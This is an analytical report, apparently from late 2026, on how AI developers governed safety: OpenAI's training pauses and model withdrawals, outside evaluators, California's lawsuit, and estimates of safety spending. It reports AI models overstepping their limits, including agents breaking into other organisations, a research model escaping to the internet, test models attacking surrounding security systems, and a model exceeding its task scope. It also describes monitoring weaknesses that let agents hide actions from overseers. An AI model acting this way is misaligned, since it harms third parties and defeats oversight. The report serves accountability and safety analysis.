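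OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that Astra, a model not involved in the breach, had performed so well in tests that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability. This gave OpenAI a second reason for caution, and it paused some of its work on the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times that a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

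This is the clearest case of a written threshold affecting a decision before the model had harmed anyone. OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was not Critical, which is how a cautious company should treat an uncertain test. The recent breach surely made this easier, since executives who had just apologised to another company were unlikely to interpret the result optimistically.

Altman explained that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause to continue. Four days before the training pause was announced, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might now release models at different times as both prepared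 to go public.

Under the new procedures, if the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that those teams must stop the run immediately if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's own wording is slightly weaker, saying that they "are expected to" do so. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

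OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Customers would get a version with the advanced hacking functions restricted. A small group of testers would get access to those functions, and more defenders would get access later. The company warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

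The company's figures improved a good deal. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models were given very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

The 91.5% figure means that Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, though other safeguards might then have stopped them. OpenAI judged the combined safeguards sufficient, but its framework set no minimum refusal rate, so nobody can say whether 80% would have been too low or whether 91.5% only just passed. The threshold required the company to stop and add protections, but its executives decided when they had added enough.

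### The second pause and the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, while trying to identify the writer of a blog post, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and put questions to a public chatbot. The incident was minor compared with the July breach, but it was a useful test of the new procedures.

The monitoring worked well, flagging the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was meant to stop automatically but didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). If the alert belonged to the most serious category, the run continued for about two hours past the 30-minute deadline. A company can spend heavily on detecting a problem and still lose much of the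 benefit if nobody acts on the alert in time.

OpenAI then paused training and most internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It assigned teams of agents to attack copies of its systems, and they found ways out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. The company fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company found no escape route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot.

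A pilot review earlier in the year by METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had been less reassuring. It found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

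Shortly before training resumed, OpenAI proposed safety cases that would require a company to justify continuing a run. In July and September, by contrast, someone had to find a reason to stop.

During the second pause, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The news came at an awkward time, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

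No outsider had reported harm from GPT-6.1 Astra, so this decision is stronger evidence of restraint than either training pause. However, OpenAI did not publish the score the model had needed, and it had several other products to sell. It had added two models to the GPT-6 range the week before and said more were coming soon. By December, Gray Swan was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI lost a planned launch and suffered some embarrassment from the withdrawal, but it did not have to leave the market.

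### The role of the Safety and Security Committee

The committee can halt a release, and it had several occasions to do so during these months. Its only clearly documented involvement came after the breach, when OpenAI (2026) said that it was conducting its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The company's long statements about the first pause and the release of Astra attribute the decisions to "we" and do not mention the committee.

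This fits the written procedure, in which management decides and the committee oversees. The committee may have questioned management closely about Astra, or it may have received a presentation and raised no objection. No public evidence shows that it ordered either pause or the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra. If it had, OpenAI would have had some reason to announce it, as proof that its unusual structure worked. But a committee with a veto can influence management without using it, because executives may hold back a model they expect the committee to reject.

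Christiano joined the committee a few days after Astra's release began. He wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet judge the committee by that standard.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

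Later in the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the breach. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies, that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. They maintain that they followed the working norms of the time. They are parties to a dispute, and OpenAI may have had reasons that it cannot discuss. But part-time directors rely on employees to tell them what management has left out, so even a mistaken belief that candour leads to dismissal would weaken the committee.

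### Pauses at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic soon slowed down too, although it had earlier said it did not need to pause. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August it said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November it suspended the general release of new advanced models. Its framework did not clearly require any of these steps, so they were largely voluntary.

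Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, presumably because companies already hold back models when they should. A single delay that Meta itself chose and described is weak support for this argument, particularly since Zuckerberg also controls the company's shareholder votes.

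In these cases, as in OpenAI's, executives announced a temporary measure, usually after an incident or a worrying test, and decided when it could end. None of the three companies had published in advance what conditions would allow work to resume.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

Having outsiders present when companies make these decisions would be a more lasting check. On 12 September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

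OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. The table draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
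| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, a narrower subject than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee reveals something important during the investigation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

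They still fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they can speak only to some staff, and the projects are temporary. None of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its safety commitments. An evaluator could therefore find that a monitor works badly without learning that a manager had decided to launch anyway, which is what a board would most need to know.

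OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi considers that plausible. The accord's commitments fall short of what Altman called for. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's public promise. "Nobody had a good answer," he wrote. Balesni has a grievance against the company, but the terms of the agreements support his account.

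OpenAI has therefore kept only part of its promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a second project, lasting eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which would bring OpenAI closer to what Altman promised.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on the day the company signed these agreements. Attorney General Bonta filed a 31-page complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Other states had also demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition that blamed the breach on inadequate safeguards and oversight.

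The complaint makes two claims, both under laws that apply to any business. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. The state alleges that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

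Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The count may include anything from a serious break-in to an agent visiting a website it should not have. Two of the more serious allegations are that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face breach, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

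The state also alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed, which would make the breach "entirely foreseeable". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds the allegation that the company ignored or missed earlier escapes while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. OpenAI's own report supports the claim that it missed warnings. A court has yet to decide whether the company also deceived the public, which depends on what it said and what it knew at the time.

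Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would bring $400,000 in penalties, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court might reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. But the order matters more than the penalties, because it could turn safeguards that OpenAI adopted voluntarily into requirements that its executives cannot remove.

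The state's named defendants are OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to oversee the company. If the case goes to trial, evidence about what the Foundation's committee knew could become public for the first time.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office maintains that OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

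Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and a company that reports 80 failures looks worse than one that never counted its own. If disclosure leads mainly to lawsuits, companies will have less reason to investigate thoroughly. But other companies' failures do not make the problem less dangerous or show that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on either claim.

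### Do the pauses show that limits work?

An optimistic reading is that OpenAI's safety rules have become strong enough to override a launch date. The company stopped valuable work twice in three months, delayed its flagship model and withdrew the next one. It did this while preparing to sell shares, with close competitors and no regulator forcing it to. Few people would have predicted that in 2023, when the attempt to remove Altman failed.

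A sceptic would reply that the first pause followed a break-in at another company and the second followed another escape. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also began to rewrite its framework after the breach. The protections that would have stopped the July attack already existed, but the company had not applied them to its tests. Executives chose when to stop and when to start again, so other executives, or the same ones if the company had less money, might choose differently.

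The sceptic is more convincing on training, though the optimist has a fair case on releases. OpenAI held back Astra because of the Critical threshold, before the model had hurt anyone, and withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. Both decisions concerned products, for which the company had written rules and regular reviews. It had fewer rules for the laboratory and wrote most of them after something had gone wrong.

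Discretion has some merit. No threshold covered the model that attacked Hugging Face, so if executives had acted only when a rule required it, they might have kept training. But discretion also lets executives decide against pausing. Outsiders can't tell whether the next pause will come before an accident, and a board can't rely on a precaution that depends on the willingness of the people it is meant to restrain.

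These pauses also lasted only days or weeks, so they don't show what a company would do if its safeguards needed another year and a rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic had that situation in mind when it gave up its promise to pause.

The public record is also incomplete, and the gaps could make safety limits look either more or less effective than they are. Companies don't usually announce that a safety team persuaded a manager to abandon a risky project, so successful limits may be more common than they appear. Zico Kolter's evidence that his committee had twice asked for delays came out only because he testified in a lawsuit. But managers who quietly waive a test don't announce that either. Failures tend to become public when they affect another organisation, while companies can publicise their own restraint whenever it suits them. The number of known incidents and pauses is therefore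 weak evidence of how often companies follow their safety rules.

| Case | Who decided | Written rule | Cost | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, 2023 | Four of six directors | Power to dismiss the chief executive; no safety rule cited | Threatened loss of most staff | Yes, within five days |
| Anthropic's military limits, 2026 | Management, with Amodei refusing publicly | Limits on two named uses | A contract worth up to $200 million, and a government blacklist | No |
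| Restricted release of Mythos | Management, reportedly encouraged by trustees | None that required it | Sales to ordinary users | Unclear |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Management | No threshold covered the model in the breach | Two weeks of some training; longer for the largest run | Ended after new safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Management; the committee's part is not public | Critical level of the Preparedness Framework | Delay and restricted hacking functions | Released with restrictions, with wider access planned |
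| OpenAI's second training pause | Management | No published condition for stopping or resuming | 11 days, and one model abandoned | Ended after repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Management; the committee's part is not public | A safety standard with no published pass mark | A planned launch | No, but a successor followed |
| Anthropic's pauses from August | Management | None that clearly required them | Several weeks of some training and tests; later, new releases | Training pause was temporary |
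| Meta's delay of Muse | Management | Not stated | A later launch | Unclear |

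## Spending disclosures: safety work against growth investment

Outsiders can see when a company announces a pause, but not what it routinely spends on safety. By early December 2026, no audited figure for safety or enforcement spending had come to light for any of the six developers. The available information consists of a few percentages, pledges and staff numbers, which measure such different things that nobody can add them up or use them to rank the companies.

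### Safety in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's stock market listing was the best chance so far of getting such a figure, because a company that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts. But the draft prospectus gave no amount for safety research, and Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to The Indian Express. Detailed press reports on the October prospectus and its November amendment don't mention a safety budget either.

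How companies keep accounts is part of the reason. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists three main costs: serving customers, research and development (R&D), and sales and marketing, which includes fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. It does not list safety separately. Salaries for researchers who study deception in models presumably count as R&D, while software that scans customers' conversations may count as a cost of serving them. An accountant could therefore audit all three totals without calculating how much the company spent on safety.

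Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that safety research competes with model development for computing power, skilled researchers and money. Money looks the least scarce of the three. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), raising roughly $79 billion before fees.

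Computing power is much tighter, since Anthropic says its customers want more of it than the company has. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of computing that served customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue on average. Using a dollar's worth of that capacity for safety tests may therefore cost the company several dollars in sales. The last dollar's worth probably earns less than the average, but the tests still cost the company more than their computing bill. Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. A board that approved a generous safety budget in dollars would do little to secure computing for safety work if someone else allocated the chips.

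### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, gives the most specific figures on safety's share. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D went to safety work. The share was about 12% for AI-driven R&D, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

The 6% is a share of all the computing that Anthropic used to develop AI, whether people or AI systems did the work. It excludes the computing that serves customers. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the 12% is a share of only the computing for research that AI carried out itself. That computing is part of the larger total, so the two percentages can't be added. If AI-driven work used a quarter of the research computing, it would contribute 3 of the 6 percentage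 points, and safety's share of the remaining computing would be 4%. AI-driven work can't have used much more than half, because at half, its safety research would already account for the full 6%.

Anthropic counted projects that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so it calls the figures conservative. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably might reduce accidental damage and also make customers willing to pay more for it. A rival that counted such projects as safety work could report a far higher safety percentage for the same research. Anthropic also cautioned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

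Anthropic still had a sound reason to measure computing. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outsider can check how many hours a cluster of chips ran more easily than whether a researcher spent a given day on safety. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measurements like these from inside the company, but the July percentages are its own figures.

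Anthropic also published figures on how it oversees its agents, which relate more closely to enforcement. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its busiest internal platform at any one time. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. Another system checks the records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people, as Mint reported.

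These are unusually good data on what a monitoring system does, but they don't include what it costs. They also don't show whether 50 is the number of cases that need human review or the number that the available staff have time to read. A director judging whether the company spends enough on enforcement would learn more from knowing which it is than from the 6%.

It isn't clear whether the 6% includes this monitoring. At the 20% rate that OpenAI estimated for its own monitoring, monitoring would take a sixth (about 17%) of the combined total, more than the 12% that Anthropic reports for all safety work in AI-driven research. Anthropic may spend proportionally less on monitoring its agents, or it may count some of that spending elsewhere.

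### From 6% to an amount in dollars

A rough calculation gives an idea of the sum involved. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware subtracted the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If 6% of this went to safety, the amount was

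0.06 × $5.93 billion = $356 million.

The estimate equals about 2.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the same six months ($16.29 billion), or 4% of its total computing costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that sales, marketing and partnerships cost the company $3.2 billion, about nine times the estimate, though most of that was fees to partners such as the cloud companies.

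The $356 million is not a reliable figure for Anthropic's safety budget, because the 6% comes from one week in July, after the half-year had ended. One large training run could change the split from one week to the next. The 6% also predates the changes Anthropic made in August, when it paused some of its riskier training.

The two figures in the multiplication also cover different things. The $5.93 billion includes internal use that hardly counts as AI research, such as an Anthropic lawyer asking Claude to summarise a contract. If a fifth of the $5.93 billion went to such use, the estimate would fall to about $285 million.

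The 2.2% figure excludes staff. Anthropic's revenue and its operating loss of $693 million imply total operating costs of about $17 billion for the half-year, so computing accounts for only a little more than half. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi. If a tenth of them worked on safety at a cost of $1 million each a year (both figures are invented), they would add $265 million per half-year and bring the total to $621 million, or 3.8% of revenue. An outsider cannot tell which percentage is closer to the truth.

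The estimate also combines research with enforcement, and it probably omits much of the enforcement. A hypothetical example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, illustrates the problem. The company in the example uses 64% of its computing for research that makes models more capable, 4% for other research, such as safety work, and another 4% for safeguard classifiers, the programs that check for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or stands idle.

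If all the other research were safety work, safety's share of research at this company would be 4 ÷ 68, or about 6%, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. This share excludes the classifiers, which use just as much computing, so the company could switch off half of them and still truthfully report 6%.

### Audited disclosure of computing

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish a full breakdown of how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks. The main purpose is to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the breakdown would also provide better figures on safety work.

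A company would first log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person responsible, the model and the data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. An outside auditor would then check the result. To discourage misleading labels, the company would describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it says do not improve capabilities.

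Their definition of capability work is stricter than Anthropic's. It includes any project that makes models more capable, even if the project mainly improves safety, so Anthropic's 6% might shrink under their rules. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw and that a company under pressure would have reason to misclassify its work. They think additional safeguards could let auditors limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the error may be small enough to detect whether a company has stopped training large models, but it would be larger than the safety share they were trying to measure.

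For corporate governance, the most promising part of the proposal is where companies would disclose their spending. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it into financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures thoroughly themselves to be sure they weren't lying. Directors have much less reason to ask how a percentage was calculated when it appears in a blog post.

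### Enforcement costs outside the budget

Some of the largest costs of enforcement are lost revenue, which does not appear as spending. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, The Indian Express reported. Its revenue for the period was $33.24 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them.

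Many of these breaches may be unrelated to severe harm, since customers can also violate commercial terms. But the sum is several times the estimated spending on safety computing, and it gives a company a reason to investigate slowly. Hiring more investigators would cost Anthropic their salaries and, if they were effective, some of its sales. Anthropic expects the proportion to fall as it enforces its rules more strictly, and warned investors that it doesn't know how much revenue it will lose as a result.

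Spending figures also leave out what a developer loses through delay. Anthropic put off the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Almost any definition of enforcement spending would include security engineers' pay during that month, but not the value of having the model a month sooner, which may well have been greater.

### Commitments to growth

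Anthropic's infrastructure commitments are far larger than these uncertain millions. According to The Indian Express, Reuters counted at least $518 billion of future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the draft prospectus. Tom's Hardware totalled the deals in the October version at $782 billion to $807 billion, and the New York Times also put the maximum at $807 billion. The Tech Portal's later figure of about $895.4 billion covers the purchases and leases in the November amendment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gives $900.9 billion. The rise comes partly from new contracts and partly from different choices about what to include.

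Anthropic may not spend all of this money. The table lists the largest arrangements that Tom's Hardware found and the conditions for ending them.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Only on default |
| Google and other suppliers of Google's chips, for delivery in 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion, estimated | Not stated; payments depend on the capacity delivered |
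| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |

The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic cannot easily leave total about $431 billion. That is roughly half the maximum, and a better measure of what the company is obliged to pay.

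Dividing $356 million by $431 billion would give a misleading ratio of safety to growth spending, because the first figure is an estimate for six months, the second covers up to ten years, and safety work will use some of the computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. If safety's share of total computing stayed at 4%, it would receive about $4.1 billion of that each year, nearly six times the present estimate when annualized. Safety work could therefore grow substantially while its share of computing stayed constant, and it might grow even if that share fell.

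The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold each year. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, an average of $5.8 billion a month.

These bills matter for safety because they continue during a pause. About 80% of the commitments in the draft prospectus either could not be cancelled or were payable regardless of use. Anthropic's income is less secure, because around 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage of Claude, and many can cut back at short notice. The company told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei has said that Anthropic would go bankrupt if he misjudged the growth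 in demand by a year.

A board that approves such contracts is therefore also deciding how expensive it will be to hold back a model later. An ordinary capital budget would record the price of the chips but not how the commitment limits the company's freedom to stop. Directors could ask for an estimate of how many months the company could go without a major release before it had trouble paying its suppliers. For now, Anthropic's large cash reserve would let it pause for some time. Training capacity left idle by a pause could also serve customers or run safety experiments. Dean and Larsen give an example in which capability research falls from 66% of computing to 20% and 51% goes to serving customers.

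The large technology companies invest on a similar scale every year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times tally after their first-quarter results. This overstates their investment in frontier AI because it includes data centres for all their cloud customers as well as for their own models. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build some of the capacity that Anthropic will rent, so adding this total to Anthropic's commitments would count some data centres twice. Unlike for Anthropic, there isn't even a sample week to compare with these companies' investment.

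### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve computing power for safety. In July 2023 it set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the four years.

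The words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of the computing OpenAI had in mid-2023, though many people remembered it as a fifth of all the company's computing. Suppose OpenAI had 1 unit of computing a year at the time and its supply then tripled annually, the rate at which Epoch AI says OpenAI's computing spending has been growing. Over four years it would use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. A fifth of the original unit in each year comes to 0.8 units, or 2% of the total. The pledged share would fall from 20% of OpenAI's computing in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth.

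OpenAI does not appear to have kept even the narrower promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published how much compute the team received, so the evidence comes from former staff and unnamed sources, whose accounts agree.

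The pledge failed most of the tests of a non-negotiable requirement. It specified an amount of computing but no delivery schedule, and nobody outside management was responsible for checking. The executives who made the pledge could also postpone it when the team's requests competed with those of product teams. If the company had written the amount into its quarterly budgets, with a report to the board's safety committee, the shortfall would at least have been visible within months.

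### Engineers moved to security

Staff numbers could fill some of the gap that computing figures leave. After its security failures in 2026, OpenAI said it had moved 25% of its production engineers to security. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and security work after incidents of its own.

OpenAI's 25% is a share of its production engineers alone, so it may represent fewer people than Anthropic's 150 engineers. OpenAI moved 100 people if it had 400 production engineers, and 500 if it had 2,000. Anthropic's 150 engineers are about 2.8% of its 5,300 employees. They would be a larger share of its engineers, but that share can't be calculated without knowing how many engineers it has. Neither figure includes the people who were already doing this work.

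An emergency transfer of engineers also commits less money than a standing budget. At the same invented figure of $1 million per engineer per year, a team of 150 costs about $37.5 million if it returns to product work after three months, and $150 million every year if the company keeps the posts. A transfer can be the right response to a breach, since experienced engineers already know the systems and hiring takes months. But the product teams will want their people back, and some of the work, such as reading alerts and testing for new escape routes, must continue indefinitely after the emergency.

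A transfer adds lasting capacity only if the company creates permanent posts and says who may cut them. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures don't show whether either company has done this. A board could find out by asking how many permanent enforcement posts are in next year's budget, how many of them are vacant, and who can move the staff elsewhere.

Outside estimates of safety headcount are scarce and go out of date quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He knew the organisation well, but he had already left it, and his count depended on which jobs he thought qualified. It excluded most of the people who enforce usage policies or protect the company's computers. A company could double those teams while its long-term safety research shrank,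 or the reverse, and a single headcount for "safety" would not show either change.

### Why published papers are a poor measure

Because companies publish little about their spending, some researchers count scientific papers instead. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research published worldwide between 2017 and 2022. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, and classed 1,178 (12.5%) as safety and reliability work.

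The two counts covered different research, so the sixfold difference does not show that these institutions care six times as much about safety as everyone else. The Observatory's total included AI research of all kinds from around the world, while Strauss and colleagues looked only at recent systems and leading institutions. They also chose a category broad enough to include reliability. Depending on the definition, a paper on making a chatbot more accurate could count as safety research or as product development.

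Even a perfect count of papers would be a poor measure of spending, because papers differ enormously in cost. Two people with a modest number of chips might write a paper on interpreting a small model, while a large training run can cost far more and lead to no paper. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their best capability research secret and to publish their safety research, which others can use and which improves the company's reputation. If a company stopped publishing capability research, safety would make up 100% of its papers even if its safety spending stayed the same.

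Publication counts barely capture enforcement. Staff who monitor overnight for escaped agents don't write papers about it, and companies have good reason not to publish details of the weaknesses their testers find. Publication shares can still help identify neglected topics. Strauss and colleagues found that companies were concentrating their research on work before release, such as alignment and testing, and giving less attention to problems that arise once people use the models.

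### Numerators and denominators

The table shows what each main figure measures. A blank denominator means the figure is an amount rather than a share.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Anthropic's computing for safety research, excluding work that helped capability equally | Computing for all its AI R&D | 13–20 July 2026 | Soni; Mint |
| 12% | The same, within AI-driven R&D | Computing for AI-driven R&D | 13–20 July 2026 | Soni; Mint |
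| 2.2% | $356 million, an estimate of Anthropic's safety computing | Revenue of $16.29 billion | First half of 2026, with a percentage from July | Calculated from Tom's Hardware and Soni |
| 5–7% | Anthropic's revenue from customers it later found in violation | All revenue | First nine months of 2026 | The Indian Express |
| Up to $807 billion | Anthropic's computing deals, some of them conditional | | October 2026 | Tom's Hardware; The Indian Express |
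| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's committed purchases and leases | | November 2026 | The Tech Portal |
| $725 billion | Planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | | 2026 | Financial Times |
| 20% | Computing promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team over four years | Computing secured by July 2023 | July 2023 | OpenAI |
| 25% | OpenAI production engineers moved to security | All its production engineers | 2026 | OpenAI |
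| 2.8% | About 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved | About 5,300 employees | 2026 | Anthropic; thezvi |
| 2% | Published papers on AI safety | All published AI research | 2017–2022 | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| 12.5% | Papers on safety and reliability | Papers on generative AI from 11 institutions | January 2020 to March 2025 | Strauss and colleagues |

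## Comparisons and models: how much spending would be enough

A board with complete figures for its safety spending would still have to decide whether the amount was enough. It could make a rough comparison with spending in other industries that can do serious harm. Economists have also tried to calculate the right amount from the size of the risk.

### What other industries spend

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive told shareholders that the bank, the largest in America, was spending about $9 billion a year by 2015 on "controls", a broad category that includes compliance with financial regulation. That was up from $6 billion in 2011, and came to about 15% of the bank's operating costs, or 10% of its revenue. Meta said it would spend more than $5 billion on safety and security in 2021, about 7% of its costs that year, or 4% of its revenue.

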